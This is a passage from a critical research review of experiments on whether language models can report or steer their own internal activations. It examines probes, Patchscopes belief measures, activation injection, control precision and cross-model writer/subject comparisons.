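Averaging over layers could hide evidence of access, however. Activations at the lowest layers are still close to the word embeddings, so a probe that uses the embeddings has an easier task there. If the probe beat the language model by ten points at the lower layers and lost by ten at the upper ones, the averages would be equal, but the upper layers might still offer evidence of access. There is little room for this with the larger model, because an average close to 100% means that few layers can be much lower. For the other models and components, a layer-by-layer comparison would be useful.

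Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the model and the probe use the same method. Suppose each labels 80% of the sentences correctly. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every sentence. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In that case, the model must be using information that the probe lacks, or using the same information differently. Measuring how often they agree would therefore provide more evidence about the model's method than a second pair of matching curves.

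Singh and colleagues say in their limitations section that the probe's accuracy is enough to show that the reported results do not require privileged access, though other versions of the task might. That seems right, because an outsider with the text did as well as the model. The model's success on these labels therefore can't count as evidence for privileged access, even if the model did use some.

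No experiment can use labels that nobody could predict from the text, because the activations follow from the text and the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can compute them. The model therefore has to be compared with an outsider whose computation is limited, which is why Song and colleagues, in their definition of privileged access, restrict the outsider to the same amount of computation as the model or less. Singh and colleagues regard their own results as further cases in which models fail that standard. Here the outsider is a linear classifier on averaged word embeddings, which outperforms the language model with a tiny fraction of the computation.

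For a useful target direction, a classifier given the activations would predict the labels well, while a simple predictor given only the text would do badly with the same number of examples. Activations should also vary a lot along the direction, so that a model's failure to report the labels would be informative. If a model reported the labels better than the text-only predictor, the semantic-cue explanation would be doubtful, at least until someone found a better text-only predictor.

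### What labels from activations add

Ji-An and colleagues defend their design by comparing it with the two methods it combines. Probing alone can detect a feature such as morality in the activations, but it can't determine whether the model can report that feature. In their example of Claude adding two numbers, a probe could find the rough estimate of 92 in the activations even though the model didn't mention it. In ordinary in-context learning, the labels come from human annotators or an algorithm, so a researcher can see the model learn them but doesn't know which internal states they correspond to.

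Labels computed from the activations close that gap. The same procedure works for any direction at any layer, so it allows comparisons that asking the model directly would not, such as between early and late components. The tests by Singh and colleagues do not undermine this gain in precision, or the researchers' early statement that they were not claiming any ability beyond ordinary in-context learning.

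Ji-An and colleagues also think their method avoids a weakness of studies that ask models how confident they are. A model may have learned from its training data which kinds of answer usually go with high confidence, and then report that confidence without checking how it arrived at the answer. This worry is fair, but their own task allows a similar shortcut, which the model could learn from the prompt instead of the training data.

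In the revised version, they expect reporting to share machinery with ordinary in-context learning. They name induction heads (parts of the attention system that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it) and function vectors (compact internal summaries of the task that a set of examples demonstrates). If they are right, the model could label a new sentence by comparing it with the earlier ones and copying the digits of those it most resembles. It would use its activations to make the comparison, as it does for everything else, and it would give the same answer if the digits had come from a human annotator who happened to sort the sentences the same way.

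## Reporting the balance between two conflicting beliefs

Anyone who reads a moral scenario can guess roughly how a morality probe will score it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict something that seems harder to guess. They gave the model a question along with a false answer, and measured how strongly its activations represented the true answer and the false one while it reasoned. Then they had the model predict these measurements from labelled examples, much as Ji-An and colleagues had done with projections.

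Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues became interested in this question through Butlin and colleagues' 2023 list of possible signs of consciousness in AI systems. One sign is that a system acts on its beliefs and revises them by monitoring its own thinking. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues test for that ability but do not claim that the models are conscious.

### Measuring a belief

A belief here means a representation of a candidate answer, such as Paris, that arises in the model's activations as it processes a question. This is weaker than the ordinary sense of the word, since a model can represent Paris without taking it to be the answer.

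To detect a belief they use Patchscopes, a method in which the model puts its own activations into words. The researchers take one activation vector from the run in which the model reasons about the question. They start a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", put the vector in place of the one at "x", and let the model continue. They repeat this with the vector inserted at several different layers. If any of the continuations mentions Paris, the vector counts as encoding Paris:

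$$\psi(h, b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a continuation from } h \text{ names } b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Belief Dominance is the share of vectors that pass this test:

$$\mathrm{BD}(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L} \sum_i \sum_l \psi(h_i^{(l)}, b)$$

Here $g$ is the text that the model generates before its final answer, $|g|$ is the number of tokens in it, and $L$ is the number of layers. In practice the researchers use only the quarter of the layers where the signal is clearest, and skip tokens where neither candidate appeared. This experiment has no target direction, and the score is not a projection.

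For example, a model might be told that an anonymous Reddit post gives the answer as Rome, then asked "What is the capital of France?" If the model reasons for five tokens and the researchers examine four layers, they have 20 vectors. If 12 of these yield a mention of Paris and 5 yield a mention of Rome, BD is 0.60 for Paris and 0.25 for Rome, so Paris leads by 0.35. The two scores needn't add up to 1, because a vector can yield both names or neither.

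The measure seems to capture something beyond the words the model writes. The higher-scoring candidate matched the model's final answer in 90% of cases, while counting how often each candidate appeared in the written reasoning predicted that answer in about 73%. The exact wording of the "tell you about x" sentence has little effect on the results. With six alternative prompts, the gap between the two candidates' scores correlated at 0.94 or more with the original values.

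### From two scores to a label

The questions come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with plausible false alternatives. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept only the questions that a model could answer correctly when nobody contradicted it. For the reporting task, they used 300 of these questions, each in three versions. One version simply states the false answer, one attributes it to Encyclopedia Britannica, and one attributes it to an anonymous Reddit post. Citing Britannica instead of Reddit moved the balance in the activations towards the false answer by 0.18 in Google's Gemma 3 27B and by 0.07 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

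The researchers then sorted the scores into low, middle and high with *k*-means clustering, which finds three centres and assigns each score to the nearest. If the centres for the true answer's score were 0.15, 0.45 and 0.80, the boundaries would be halfway between them, at 0.30 and 0.625. Paris, with 0.60, would get the middle label. One more vector that yielded "Paris" would raise its score to 0.65 and change the label to high. Cases close to a boundary are common enough to affect the results. The models got 63% of them wrong, compared with 32% of those further away.

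The prompt contains 30 labelled questions, ten for each label, followed by a new question. All the labels in a prompt come from one score, either the true answer's or the false answer's, so the model only has to report one side of the balance. The instructions reuse the phrase about "the activation of your brain" and ask for only the digit.

The labels summarise reasoning that the model produced in an earlier run, averaging about 100 tokens for Llama and 70 for Gemma. In the reporting prompt, the model reads the question and has to give a digit straight away. It can't monitor the activations that the digit describes, so it has to predict how strongly Paris *would* figure if it reasoned about the question. Perhaps it can do this by starting to work out its answer. That would be a kind of self-knowledge, but closer to knowing that you tend to give way in arguments than to noticing that you're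 wavering now.

### How accurate are the reports?

Random guessing among three labels would be 33% accurate. Gemma reached 48% on the true answer's score and 42% on the false answer's, and Llama reached 46% and 54%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did about as well. Accuracy fell only from 47% to 45% when the examples and the test questions presented the false claim in different ways, so the models weren't just matching a phrase like "Reddit post" to a digit.

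A third is a lenient benchmark here, because the labels were not equally common among the test questions. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common labels the same weight. A predictor that always chose the most common label would get between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on the model and the score. If that label covers a share $p$ of the questions, its macro-F1 is

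$$\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

so 0.24 corresponds to a share of about 56%. On at least one of the four sets of labels, then, giving the same digit every time would have been right more often than either model was on any of them. The models did not know which label was most common, since their examples were balanced, and their own macro-F1 of 0.40 to 0.46 shows that they were doing more than repeating one digit. Still, the highest figure owes a lot to the mix of labels. On a balanced test set, for which Singh and colleagues give results, Llama's 54% drops to 39%.

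Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tried Winograd sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things. In "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", for example, "it" could be the flower or the bee. Gemma scored 39% to 43% on these, and Llama scored 34% to 35%, no better than guessing. One possible reason, which the researchers point out, is that Llama's scores on this task lie so close together that the three labels hardly differ. Another is that many of the candidates are people called Debbie or Tina, about whom a model has no information, so it couldn't rely on knowledge of the entities.

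### Predicting the labels from two names

Singh and colleagues suspected that the entities alone were enough to do the task. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on the layer-0 embeddings of just two names, a simpler version of the input-only probe they had used on the original task. One classifier used the subject of the question and the false answer ("France" and "Rome"), and the other used the true and false answers ("Paris" and "Rome"). Neither classifier's input included the question, the source or any sign that someone had made a false claim. The classifiers reached 48% to 57% accuracy.

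| Score to predict | Language model | Two names | Language model, balanced test | Two names, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 49–50% | 47% | 49–50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55–57% | 39% | 51–54% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 55–57% | 45% | 52–53% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 48–50% | 41% | 48–50% |

The comparison favours the classifiers in two ways, though. They learned from 450 items, while the language models had 30 examples.

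The second advantage depends on how Singh and colleagues divided the data. They describe randomly splitting 900 items into halves. The items are 300 questions in three versions each, and all three versions of a question contain the same two names. If they assigned each item separately, about three in four test items would have had another version of the same question in the training half, and a classifier could have done well partly by remembering pairs of names from training. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ruled this out for the language models by never using the same entity in both the examples and the test. Splitting the data by question and training the classifiers on 30 examples would show how much of their lead remains.

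The names probably carry some information. Singh and colleagues think the classifiers pick up something simple, such as how often an entity appears in text, because other research has linked frequency both to how well models recall a fact and to how readily they abandon it. You could guess without looking inside Llama that it will hold on to Paris as the capital of France more firmly than to the guitar as the instrument of Toko Yasuda, another CounterFact subject. If labels even partly follow such regularities, an accuracy between 40% and 50% is weak evidence that a model has consulted its own states.

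### Predicting another model's labels

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have a better argument against the idea that the models only use regularities in the text. They had Llama predict Gemma's labels and Gemma predict Llama's, and each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. If any capable reader could work out the labels from the text, each model should have predicted both sets about equally well.

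Singh and colleagues' classifiers show that someone with enough examples of a model's labels can learn to predict them from names. That doesn't explain why Llama and Gemma, given the same kind of prompt, each still had an advantage in predicting itself.

The source of the advantage is less clear. Llama and Gemma learned from different data. If Llama's data included a lot about Toko Yasuda and Gemma's included hardly anything, Llama's familiarity with her will predict its own label better than it predicts Gemma's. An outsider couldn't easily get this information from the prompt, so it would count in favour of privileged access. But it would come from what Llama learned about musicians, and wouldn't require Llama to monitor a conflict between beliefs.

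The advantage in self-prediction may also come partly from a general tendency to give certain digits. The two models' scores often agree, so the researchers used only the 356 cases out of 1,000 in which they diverged, and in all of these Gemma's score was extreme and Llama's was moderate. A model that tends to give the digits that are common among its own labels will therefore look better at predicting itself, even if it can't tell one question from another. The models do differ in which digits they tend to give. When predicting their own scores for the true answer, Llama gave the middle label 41% of the time and Gemma 17%. Shuffling each model's answers among the questions and rescoring them would show how much of the advantage comes from this tendency.

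### Changing the state but not the text

For a causal test, the researchers kept the words of the question fixed and changed the activations. They took a vector $h'$ from which Patchscopes decodes the false answer, say Rome, and added it at every token of the question after the word "Rome", at one layer near the middle of the range they had found effective:

$$h \leftarrow (h + 2h') \, \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + 2h' \rVert}$$

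The fraction restores the vector to its original length. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reason that if the models relied only on patterns in the input, their reports would stay the same.

The injection changed the reports substantially. In Gemma, high labels for the false answer's score rose from 17% to 47% of cases, and high labels for the true answer fell from 35% to 23%. The effect on the true answer was especially large in Llama, where low labels rose from 23% to 73%. A vector for an unrelated entity had little effect, moving the average label by 0.09 in the expected direction, compared with 0.52 for the false answer. On the Winograd sentences, the injection had a mixed effect in Gemma and almost none in Llama.

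The prediction for a model that only uses the text is flawed, because such a model can only read the text through its activations, so changing them changes what it reads. The injection is large enough that, if $h$ and $h'$ are equally long and at right angles, the new vector has a cosine of 0.89 with the injected vector and only 0.45 with the original. At every word of "What is the capital of France?", later layers would receive a vector closer to the one for Rome than to the one for the word itself. A model that judged the false answer's strength only from how prominent it seems in the question would therefore raise its label too.

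Singh and colleagues make much the same objection. The names alone predict the labels, so the model may be computing some function of the entities, and the injection disturbs that computation. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues largely accept this in their current version. They write that "ordinary downstream computation" could produce the shift, and that establishing a separate second-order process would require analyzing the mechanism. They also acknowledge some circularity, because they picked the injected vector on the grounds that their own measure decodes the false answer from it. The injection therefore partly changes the quantity that the label describes.

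They also ran an experiment that doesn't ask the model for a report. They told Llama to trust either the user or its own knowledge when the two conflicted, and computed a conflict score that is high when both answers are strong and about equally so. When told to trust the user, Llama adopted the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. Llama followed the instruction more often when the conflict was greater, and the researchers suggest that it may track conflict and regulate its behaviour accordingly.

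The same pattern would appear if the instruction simply shifted the balance between the two beliefs by a fixed amount. A shift of 0.3, for example, could overturn a lead of 0.1 but not one of 0.8. Instructions would then have the most influence when the beliefs were closely balanced, even if no part of the model detected that they were. This could also explain the results of a follow-up in which the researchers artificially strengthened both beliefs. Doing so flipped the answer in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the flip and 1.4% when it opposed it, as one would expect if the instruction was already shifting the balance in the direction it favoured.

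### Training a model to report an internal value

An injection is more informative if the experimenter knows exactly what the model should report afterwards. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) arranged this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* by choosing much simpler targets, such as the activation of a single neuron (one unit in a layer). They trained models to report the value at a given word, then tested them by overwriting the neuron with a different number while the model was running. A model that reads the neuron should report the new number.

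After ordinary training, the models' reports closely matched the neuron's natural values but mostly failed to match overwritten ones. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's value from other information correlated with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. So even a model trained to report an internal value may report it accurately without relying on that value.

They largely fixed this by also overwriting the neuron at random during training and teaching the model to report the substituted number. The resulting skill did not carry over to neurons or layers not used in training. Tang and colleagues also grant that their setup translates a state directly into a report, so one could call it "simply a 'probe'", and they don't claim to have produced a second-order representation.

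Their standard, which requires reports to be right for both natural and substituted values, is useful for judging the experiment with Paris and Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found modest accuracy on natural values. They showed that the labels moved in the expected direction after the injection, but not that the new labels were correct.

### Asking changes the answer

Other experiments use direct questions instead of labelled examples. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had models hold everyday conversations with a simulated user and then rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. He compared the ratings with readings from probes for the same four states. Because models tend to repeat the same one or two digits, he averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. In the first version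 of the work, on Llama-3.2-3B, these averages tracked the probe readings from before the question fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76.

The revised version, *Don't Ask*, covers eight models and reaches a much less favourable conclusion. Probe readings taken before the question explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, and readings taken after it explained 13.6%. The question moved the probe score by about three standard deviations. Adding the probe's direction to the activations shifted the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depend on something internal. But they mostly reflect the state the question produces, and even the later reading may partly pick up the rating the model is about to give.

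Martorell also had the models rate the user's state, and rate "the assistant" in the third person. If a self-rating drew on something specific to the model, it should be much closer to the rating of the assistant than to that of the user. For three of the four states it was only slightly closer, and for the fourth, focus, it was closer to the rating of the user.

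## Shifting the projection by writing a new sentence

In explicit control, a model reads a set of labelled sentences, then writes a new one to imitate a requested label. Each word it writes becomes part of its input and changes its activations. Ji-An and colleagues found that, on some directions, the new sentence's projection moves clearly towards the requested label.

A model could do this by using information about its own activations, or by noticing that the sentences marked 1 are all about kindness and writing another sentence about kindness. Baldelli and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these two methods, in which one model writes the sentences and another model's activations determine the score.

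### Measuring the shift

For explicit control, Cohen's *d* compares the sentences written to imitate label 1 with those written to imitate label 0:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}$$

Here $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the two average projections, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of sentences. The pooled deviation $s$ is a kind of average of the two standard deviations. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.4 and the pooled deviation is 0.5, then *d* = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If the projections are also normally distributed, a random sentence from the label-1 group would have a higher projection than a random sentence from the label-0 group 87% of the time. With 100 sentences in each group, the 95% confidence interval for *d* would run from about 1.3 to 1.9.

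Dividing by the spread lets us compare component 1, along which sentences differ a lot, with component 512, along which they hardly differ. It also makes *d* depend on how varied the model's writing is. Suppose a model's kind sentences are all nearly identical, and so are its cruel ones. The pooled standard deviation might fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and *d* would rise from 1.6 to 8 even though the averages are no further apart. A large *d* in explicit control may therefore come partly from repetitive writing.

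### Which directions move

Ji-An and colleagues found that models had more control over directions with a clear meaning, and over directions with high variance in activations, than over late principal components. Control also depended on the number of examples, and the expected shift is zero when there are no examples.

For the morality direction, the shift was generally larger in deeper layers and larger models, and it was larger in Llama 3 models than in Qwen 2.5 models of similar size. Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push its projections in both directions beyond the range produced by the dataset's scenarios.

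These results reveal little about how the models shift the projection. A larger model is better at working out what the sentences marked 1 have in common and at writing a clear example of it. The lowest layers encode little beyond which words are present, so a kind sentence and a cruel one probably differ less there along any moral direction. Even the extreme projections have an ordinary explanation. The scenarios in ETHICS describe everyday conduct, so a sentence about rescuing a drowning child is more extreme than most of them. Ji-An and colleagues expect prompts for extreme values to strengthen the effect, but one would expect the same if the model simply wrote more extreme sentences.

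The researchers also followed the shift through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B by projecting every layer's activations onto the morality direction from one layer. The shift grew gradually up to the layer the direction came from, then stayed about level until it dropped sharply at the last layer. The plateau makes sense because the activations are a running sum, so whatever one layer adds stays until another cancels it. Ji-An and colleagues take the final drop as a sign that parts of the last layer actively erase the control signal.

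But the last layer prepares the activations for predicting the next word, and this may disturb moral information even when the model isn't told to imitate anything. Projecting ordinary kind and cruel scenarios in the same way would test this. If the difference between them also collapses at the last layer, the drop has nothing to do with control.

### Control precision

A kind sentence differs from a cruel one in more than its morality. It may be longer, mention different people or use a different tense, so a model that aims at one direction will usually shift its projections on others too. Ji-An and colleagues measure these off-target effects with what they call control precision. For a prompt that targets component $g$, it is

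$$\text{precision}(g) = \frac{|d_g|}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |d_k|}$$

Precision is the size of the shift on the target divided by the average size of the shift over all $K$ = 512 components. If the target moves by 0.9 and the average component by 0.3, the precision is 3. A precision of 1 means the target moved no more than the average component.

In explicit control, average precision was above 1 for the targets up to component 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The researchers infer that models have a "metacognitively controllable space" with between 32 and 128 dimensions.

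That estimate rests on only seven targeted components, five of which (1, 2, 4, 8 and 32) are among the first 32. The claim that the space has at least 32 dimensions assumes that the model would also have succeeded on the other 27. The upper limit is similarly uncertain, because the researchers targeted none of the 383 components between 128 and 512.

The five successes may not even show control over five separate dimensions. A model could ignore the differences between targets and always write a kind sentence for one label and a cruel one for the other. If these sentences differ by a *d* of 1 on each of the five components and by 0.2 on all the rest, the average shift is about 0.21 and the precision is about 4.8 for each of the five targets. By this measure the model has precise control over five components, even though it can only move back and forth along a single line. A shift in the wrong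 direction would also score just as high, because the formula uses absolute values.

The threshold of 1 is also low. With 100 sentences under each instruction, the standard error of *d* is about 0.14 when there is no real effect, so a component the model can't influence will still show an absolute shift of about 0.11 on average. If the model couldn't influence any component, all components would average this shift, and precision would average about 1. The precision for an individual target would exceed 1 about 42% of the time by chance.

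A better estimate would come from a table of signed shifts, with one row per target and one column per component. The number of independent patterns among the rows would show how many separate ways the model can shift its activations. Seven rows can contain at most seven independent patterns, so establishing a 32-dimensional space would take at least 32 targets. The existing data do show that prompts aimed at early components move those components more than average, and that prompts aimed at late ones don't.

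### A kind sentence is enough

Aoki and colleagues object that a model can succeed at explicit control just by writing something obviously prosocial. Words like "help" and "kind" are typical of morally acceptable behaviour, and the activations they produce will project strongly onto the morality direction whether or not the model has any information about it. They call this the trivial mechanism and contrast it with a metacognitive mechanism, in which the model uses privileged information about the direction to manipulate its own activations. Both mechanisms can produce the same sentence with the same projection, so the size of the shift can't distinguish them.

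Ji-An and colleagues accept part of this. They introduced implicit control so that the model could not choose its words, and the shift was much smaller in that condition.

Aoki and colleagues count a quantity as privileged only if an observer cannot reliably recover it from the model's input and output texts alone. Under this definition, a shift along the morality direction, however large, can't establish privileged access.

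A principal component may not correspond to any topic a model could write about, but the model could still raise its projection by borrowing words from the sentences marked 1 or by matching their length. Using an input-only probe, Singh and colleagues showed that word choice alone carries much of the information about component labels.

Showing that a model could have succeeded this way does not show that it did. Baldelli and colleagues point out that the objection was never tested directly on free writing, because Aoki and colleagues changed the task to one in which the model repeats a fixed sentence. A direct test needs a writer who sees the same conversation but has no access to the activations that determine the score. If that writer does as well as the model, the model's success is not evidence that it has access to those activations.

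### Separating the writer from the scored model

Baldelli and colleagues distinguish the subject, the model whose activations determine the score, from the writer, the model that produces the sentences. In an ordinary neurofeedback experiment, one model is both. When they are different models, the researchers feed each of the writer's sentences into the subject as if the subject had written it, compute a score from the subject's activations, and show that score to the writer.

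They consider three hypotheses about why a subject's score might move as instructed:

- The writer learns from the conversation which sentences raise or lower the score. This needs no access to anyone's activations.
- The subject, when it writes for itself, uses access to its own activations to choose what to write.
- The subject changes how it processes a sentence, no matter who wrote it.

An outside writer has no access to the subject's activations, so informed choice can only help when the subject writes for itself. The other two explanations apply to any writer. When another model writes, the subject still sees the same instructions and scores, and could still try to adjust its processing. If models do better when writing for themselves than their general skill predicts, that would therefore point to informed choice.

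The writer gets score feedback over a session instead of a set of labelled examples. The researchers tell it that it is playing a game in which it must reply with a single sentence of 10 to 20 words that scores as high (or as low) as possible. They also warn it that the same sentence can get different scores on different turns, which happens because activations depend on the whole conversation so far. The first sentence is fixed and comes from C4, a large collection of web text. The researchers chose opening sentences that score near the middle for every subject, so that scores have room to rise or fall. The writer produces the remaining sentences, up to turn 20.

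In half the sessions, the writer knows only that there is a hidden criterion. In the other half, the researchers tell it which model's activations the score comes from and what the score measures. For example, they describe one type of score as reflecting alignment with a fixed direction among principal components 20 to 200. This description is accurate, but it is hard to see how a writer would use it to choose words.

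### Scores that are hard to guess

If the score came from a morality probe, an outside writer could probably guess the rule within a few turns, and a subject with access could do little better. Baldelli and colleagues therefore designed 42 scores, which they call readouts, and tried to make most of them hard to guess from the text. Singh and colleagues shuffled the human labels before training a probe for the same reason.

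| Family | Readouts | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Alignment with a probe direction for sentiment, morality or truthfulness |
| Principal component bands | 12 | Alignment with a random mixture of components ranked 20–199, 200–999 or 1,000–2,999 |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | Alignment with a direction in the part of the activations that a separate text encoder can't predict |
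| Trajectory geometry | 12 | How sharply or abruptly the activations change from one token to the next |

All the readouts except those for trajectory geometry use a direction, but the score is a little different from the projection that Ji-An and colleagues compute. The researchers first subtract the average activation $\mu$ over 20,000 sentences, then take the cosine of the angle between each token's activations and the direction $v$:

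$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t - \mu,\; v)$$

A cosine ignores the length of a vector, so a single token with unusually large activations can't dominate the score as it can with a projection. The researchers take these readings one third and two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

For each band of components, they drew 100 random directions and scored 2,000 sentences along each. They kept the two directions whose scores were hardest to predict from simple properties of the text, such as sentence length and word length, and from the probability the subject assigned to each sentence.

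To construct the encoder residuals, the researchers ran the 20,000 sentences through a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector summarising its content. They then fitted the best linear rule for predicting the subject's average activations from that vector, and subtracted the predictions from the actual averages. The directions come from these residuals.

The activations of successive tokens form a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Trajectory geometry readouts describe the shape of this path without using a target direction. One of them is the average angle by which the path turns at each token.

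A sample session with Qwen3.5-27B shows how little can be learned from such scores. The opening sentence, about liability for subcontractors who fail to pay their employees, scored 61 on a readout from the principal component bands. The model then wrote about an ancient library full of secrets and got 78. Its next sentence, about a mysterious artifact that glows and whispers ancient secrets, scored 21 even though the theme was very similar.

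However, a direction is "hard to guess" only relative to the filtering methods used. It can pass a check for sentence length and still track some other feature of the text. The encoder residuals exclude only what a linear rule can extract from one encoder's summary. A writer that gets enough scores can also, in principle, learn which sentences score well.

### Sessions with random scores

A readout can rise over 20 turns for reasons unrelated to the scores. The conversation gets longer, which changes the activations, and a model told to aim high may write differently from one told to aim low even before it sees any feedback. Baldelli and colleagues therefore pair each real session with a control session that is identical except that the displayed scores are random whole numbers from 0 to 100. They still measure the true readout in the control session but never show it to the writer.

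The control effect is the readout in the real session minus the readout in the control session, averaged over sentences and readouts. If the goal is a high score and the readout ends at 70 in the real session and 58 in the control session, the effect is 12 points. If the goal is a low score and the two values are 45 and 55, the difference is −10, and the researchers flip the sign so that a positive number always means success.

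Random scores are also more erratic than real ones. If a model repeats a sentence, its real score usually changes little, while a random score might jump from 12 to 90. The model may change its style in response, which could account for part of the measured effect. Baldelli and colleagues subtract the result for "low" from the result for "high", which removes any such influence that is the same under both goals. They acknowledge that random scores might also affect the model differently under the two goals, which the subtraction would not correct.

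Studies with people often use sham feedback, in which a participant sees scores recorded from someone else. These scores would rise and fall more naturally. The researchers considered replaying scores from another session but thought any choice of session would be arbitrary. They also considered showing a session's own scores in shuffled order, but rejected this because it would take too much computing.

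### The grid of writers and subjects

The experiment used five models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral's Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B. Each model wrote sentences for all five, including itself, which gave 25 pairs. Combining these pairs with 42 readouts, 20 opening sentences, two goals, two versions of the instructions and two kinds of feedback gave 168,000 sessions.

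Simply comparing how well a model does for itself with how well others do for it would be misleading, because a good writer moves everyone's scores. Baldelli and colleagues instead use the 20 pairs of different models to predict what each model should achieve for itself. They assume that the effect of writer $W$ on subject $S$ is roughly a sum:

$$\text{effect}(W \to S) \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

The average effect over the 20 pairs is $m$. The writer's competence, $a_W$, is how much more or less than average it moves scores. The subject's susceptibility, $b_S$, is how much more or less than average its scores move, regardless of the writer. Suppose the average is 3 points, and a model's competence is 5 and its susceptibility is 1. The model should move its score by 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 points when it writes for itself. If it actually moves its score by 9.5, the extra 0.5 is its diagonal excess. The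 name refers to the diagonal of the grid, where writer and subject are the same. A clearly positive excess would be evidence that the model uses its activations to choose its sentences.

The prediction for a poor writer can be negative. A model with a prediction of −4 would then have an excess of 4 points even if it didn't move its score at all. The researchers avoid this by replacing negative predictions with zero, which can only make an excess smaller.

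### Outside writers did as well

By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its scores by an average of 24 points in the instructed direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models moved theirs by no more than one point on average. The researchers scaled each readout so that 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of scores on a set of ordinary sentences. If those scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 21 points, slightly less than Gemma's average shift.

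The concept probes can't account for all of Gemma's success. They are only 6 of the 42 readouts, so their scores would have had to move by an average of 168 points to produce the overall mean of 24 on their own. Gemma must also have moved some of the scores that the researchers designed to be hard to guess. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 77 points, which is still large but more plausible.

Gemma and Qwen moved the scores of other subjects by similar amounts. The additive formula predicted their effects on themselves. Some models did slightly better for themselves than predicted and some slightly worse, but these differences were within the scatter of the other pairs, and no model had a diagonal excess significantly above zero. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that models choose sentences by accessing their activations, and that success in free writing comes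 at least partly from learning which sentences score well.

A model can learn to produce a 24-point shift by crude trial and error. Suppose it writes 19 unrelated sentences and then repeats whichever scored highest, regardless of what it means. If its sentences vary as much as the reference set, the best of the 19 will score about 40 points above the middle on average. The real gain would be smaller, because a model's sentences are probably less varied than a sample from the web and because repeating a sentence later changes its score, but it could still easily reach 24 points.

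How often each model repeated itself fits this explanation reasonably well. Across all sessions, Qwen repeated its previous sentence word for word in 28.5% of consecutive valid turns and Gemma in 21.6%, but Mistral did so in only 1.8% and OLMo in none. GPT-OSS is an exception. It repeated itself 14.9% of the time and still failed to move its scores, since repetition only helps a model that has already found a good sentence.

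### What the comparison could miss

The additive formula is an approximation, and the results suggest it may fail when the writer has no skill. A subject's susceptibility then makes no difference to its scores, and two of the five writers, Mistral and OLMo, didn't move any subject's scores. Multiplying skill by susceptibility would be more natural than adding them.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that two of the five models are good writers that move most subjects' scores by 20 points, and that the other three don't move any subject's scores. Suppose also that one good writer's own scores move only half as much as other subjects' scores, so it would move them by 10 points without access to its activations. Fitting the additive formula to the 20 pairs of different models predicts that it would move them by 17.5 points. Access to its activations could then add 7 points, and the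 total of 17 would still not exceed the prediction.

That example requires large differences in how easily subjects move. Baldelli and colleagues found that Gemma and Qwen moved other subjects about as much as themselves, which makes a hidden advantage of this size unlikely. A small advantage is still possible, because failing to find a significant excess doesn't show that the excess is zero.

A writer might also use its own activations as a stand-in for another model's. Models trained on similar text probably represent sentiment or morality in similar ways, so a writer that could sense how positive its own state is might use this to raise another model's sentiment score. Under the formula, this ability would count as competence. A writer seems less likely to do this for a random mixture of late components, which has no obvious counterpart in another model.

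As with the input-only probe, equal performance doesn't prove that the method was the same. A model might use its activations when writing for itself and the scores when writing for others. Baldelli and colleagues checked for an advantage throughout the session, which makes it less plausible that access gave the subject an early advantage and outsiders matched it later.

The result applies less directly to the experiments of Ji-An and colleagues, whose models were older, were given up to 256 labelled sentences and had one attempt. A researcher could run the same test there by giving Qwen a prompt labelled with Llama's activations, having Qwen write the sentence, and measuring the shift in Llama. If *d* were as large as when Llama writes the sentence, Aoki and colleagues' objection would apply to the original task as well.

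The remaining hypothesis is that a subject changes how it processes sentences, whoever wrote them. This would raise the subject's scores with every writer, so it would count as susceptibility and can't show up as a diagonal excess. The grid still limits how large such an effect can be. If Gemma had moved its scores by 24 points mainly by changing its processing, the scores should also have moved when Mistral or OLMo was writing, and they didn't.

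This argument assumes that the subject can learn what to do from anyone's session. With a poor writer, the scores may never move enough for the subject to learn which way of processing a sentence works. An effect of one or two points could also go unnoticed next to an effect of 24 points. Baldelli and colleagues did find shifts of up to about two points in three of ten models in their experiment with fixed sentences.

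## Shifting the projection on a sentence the model did not choose

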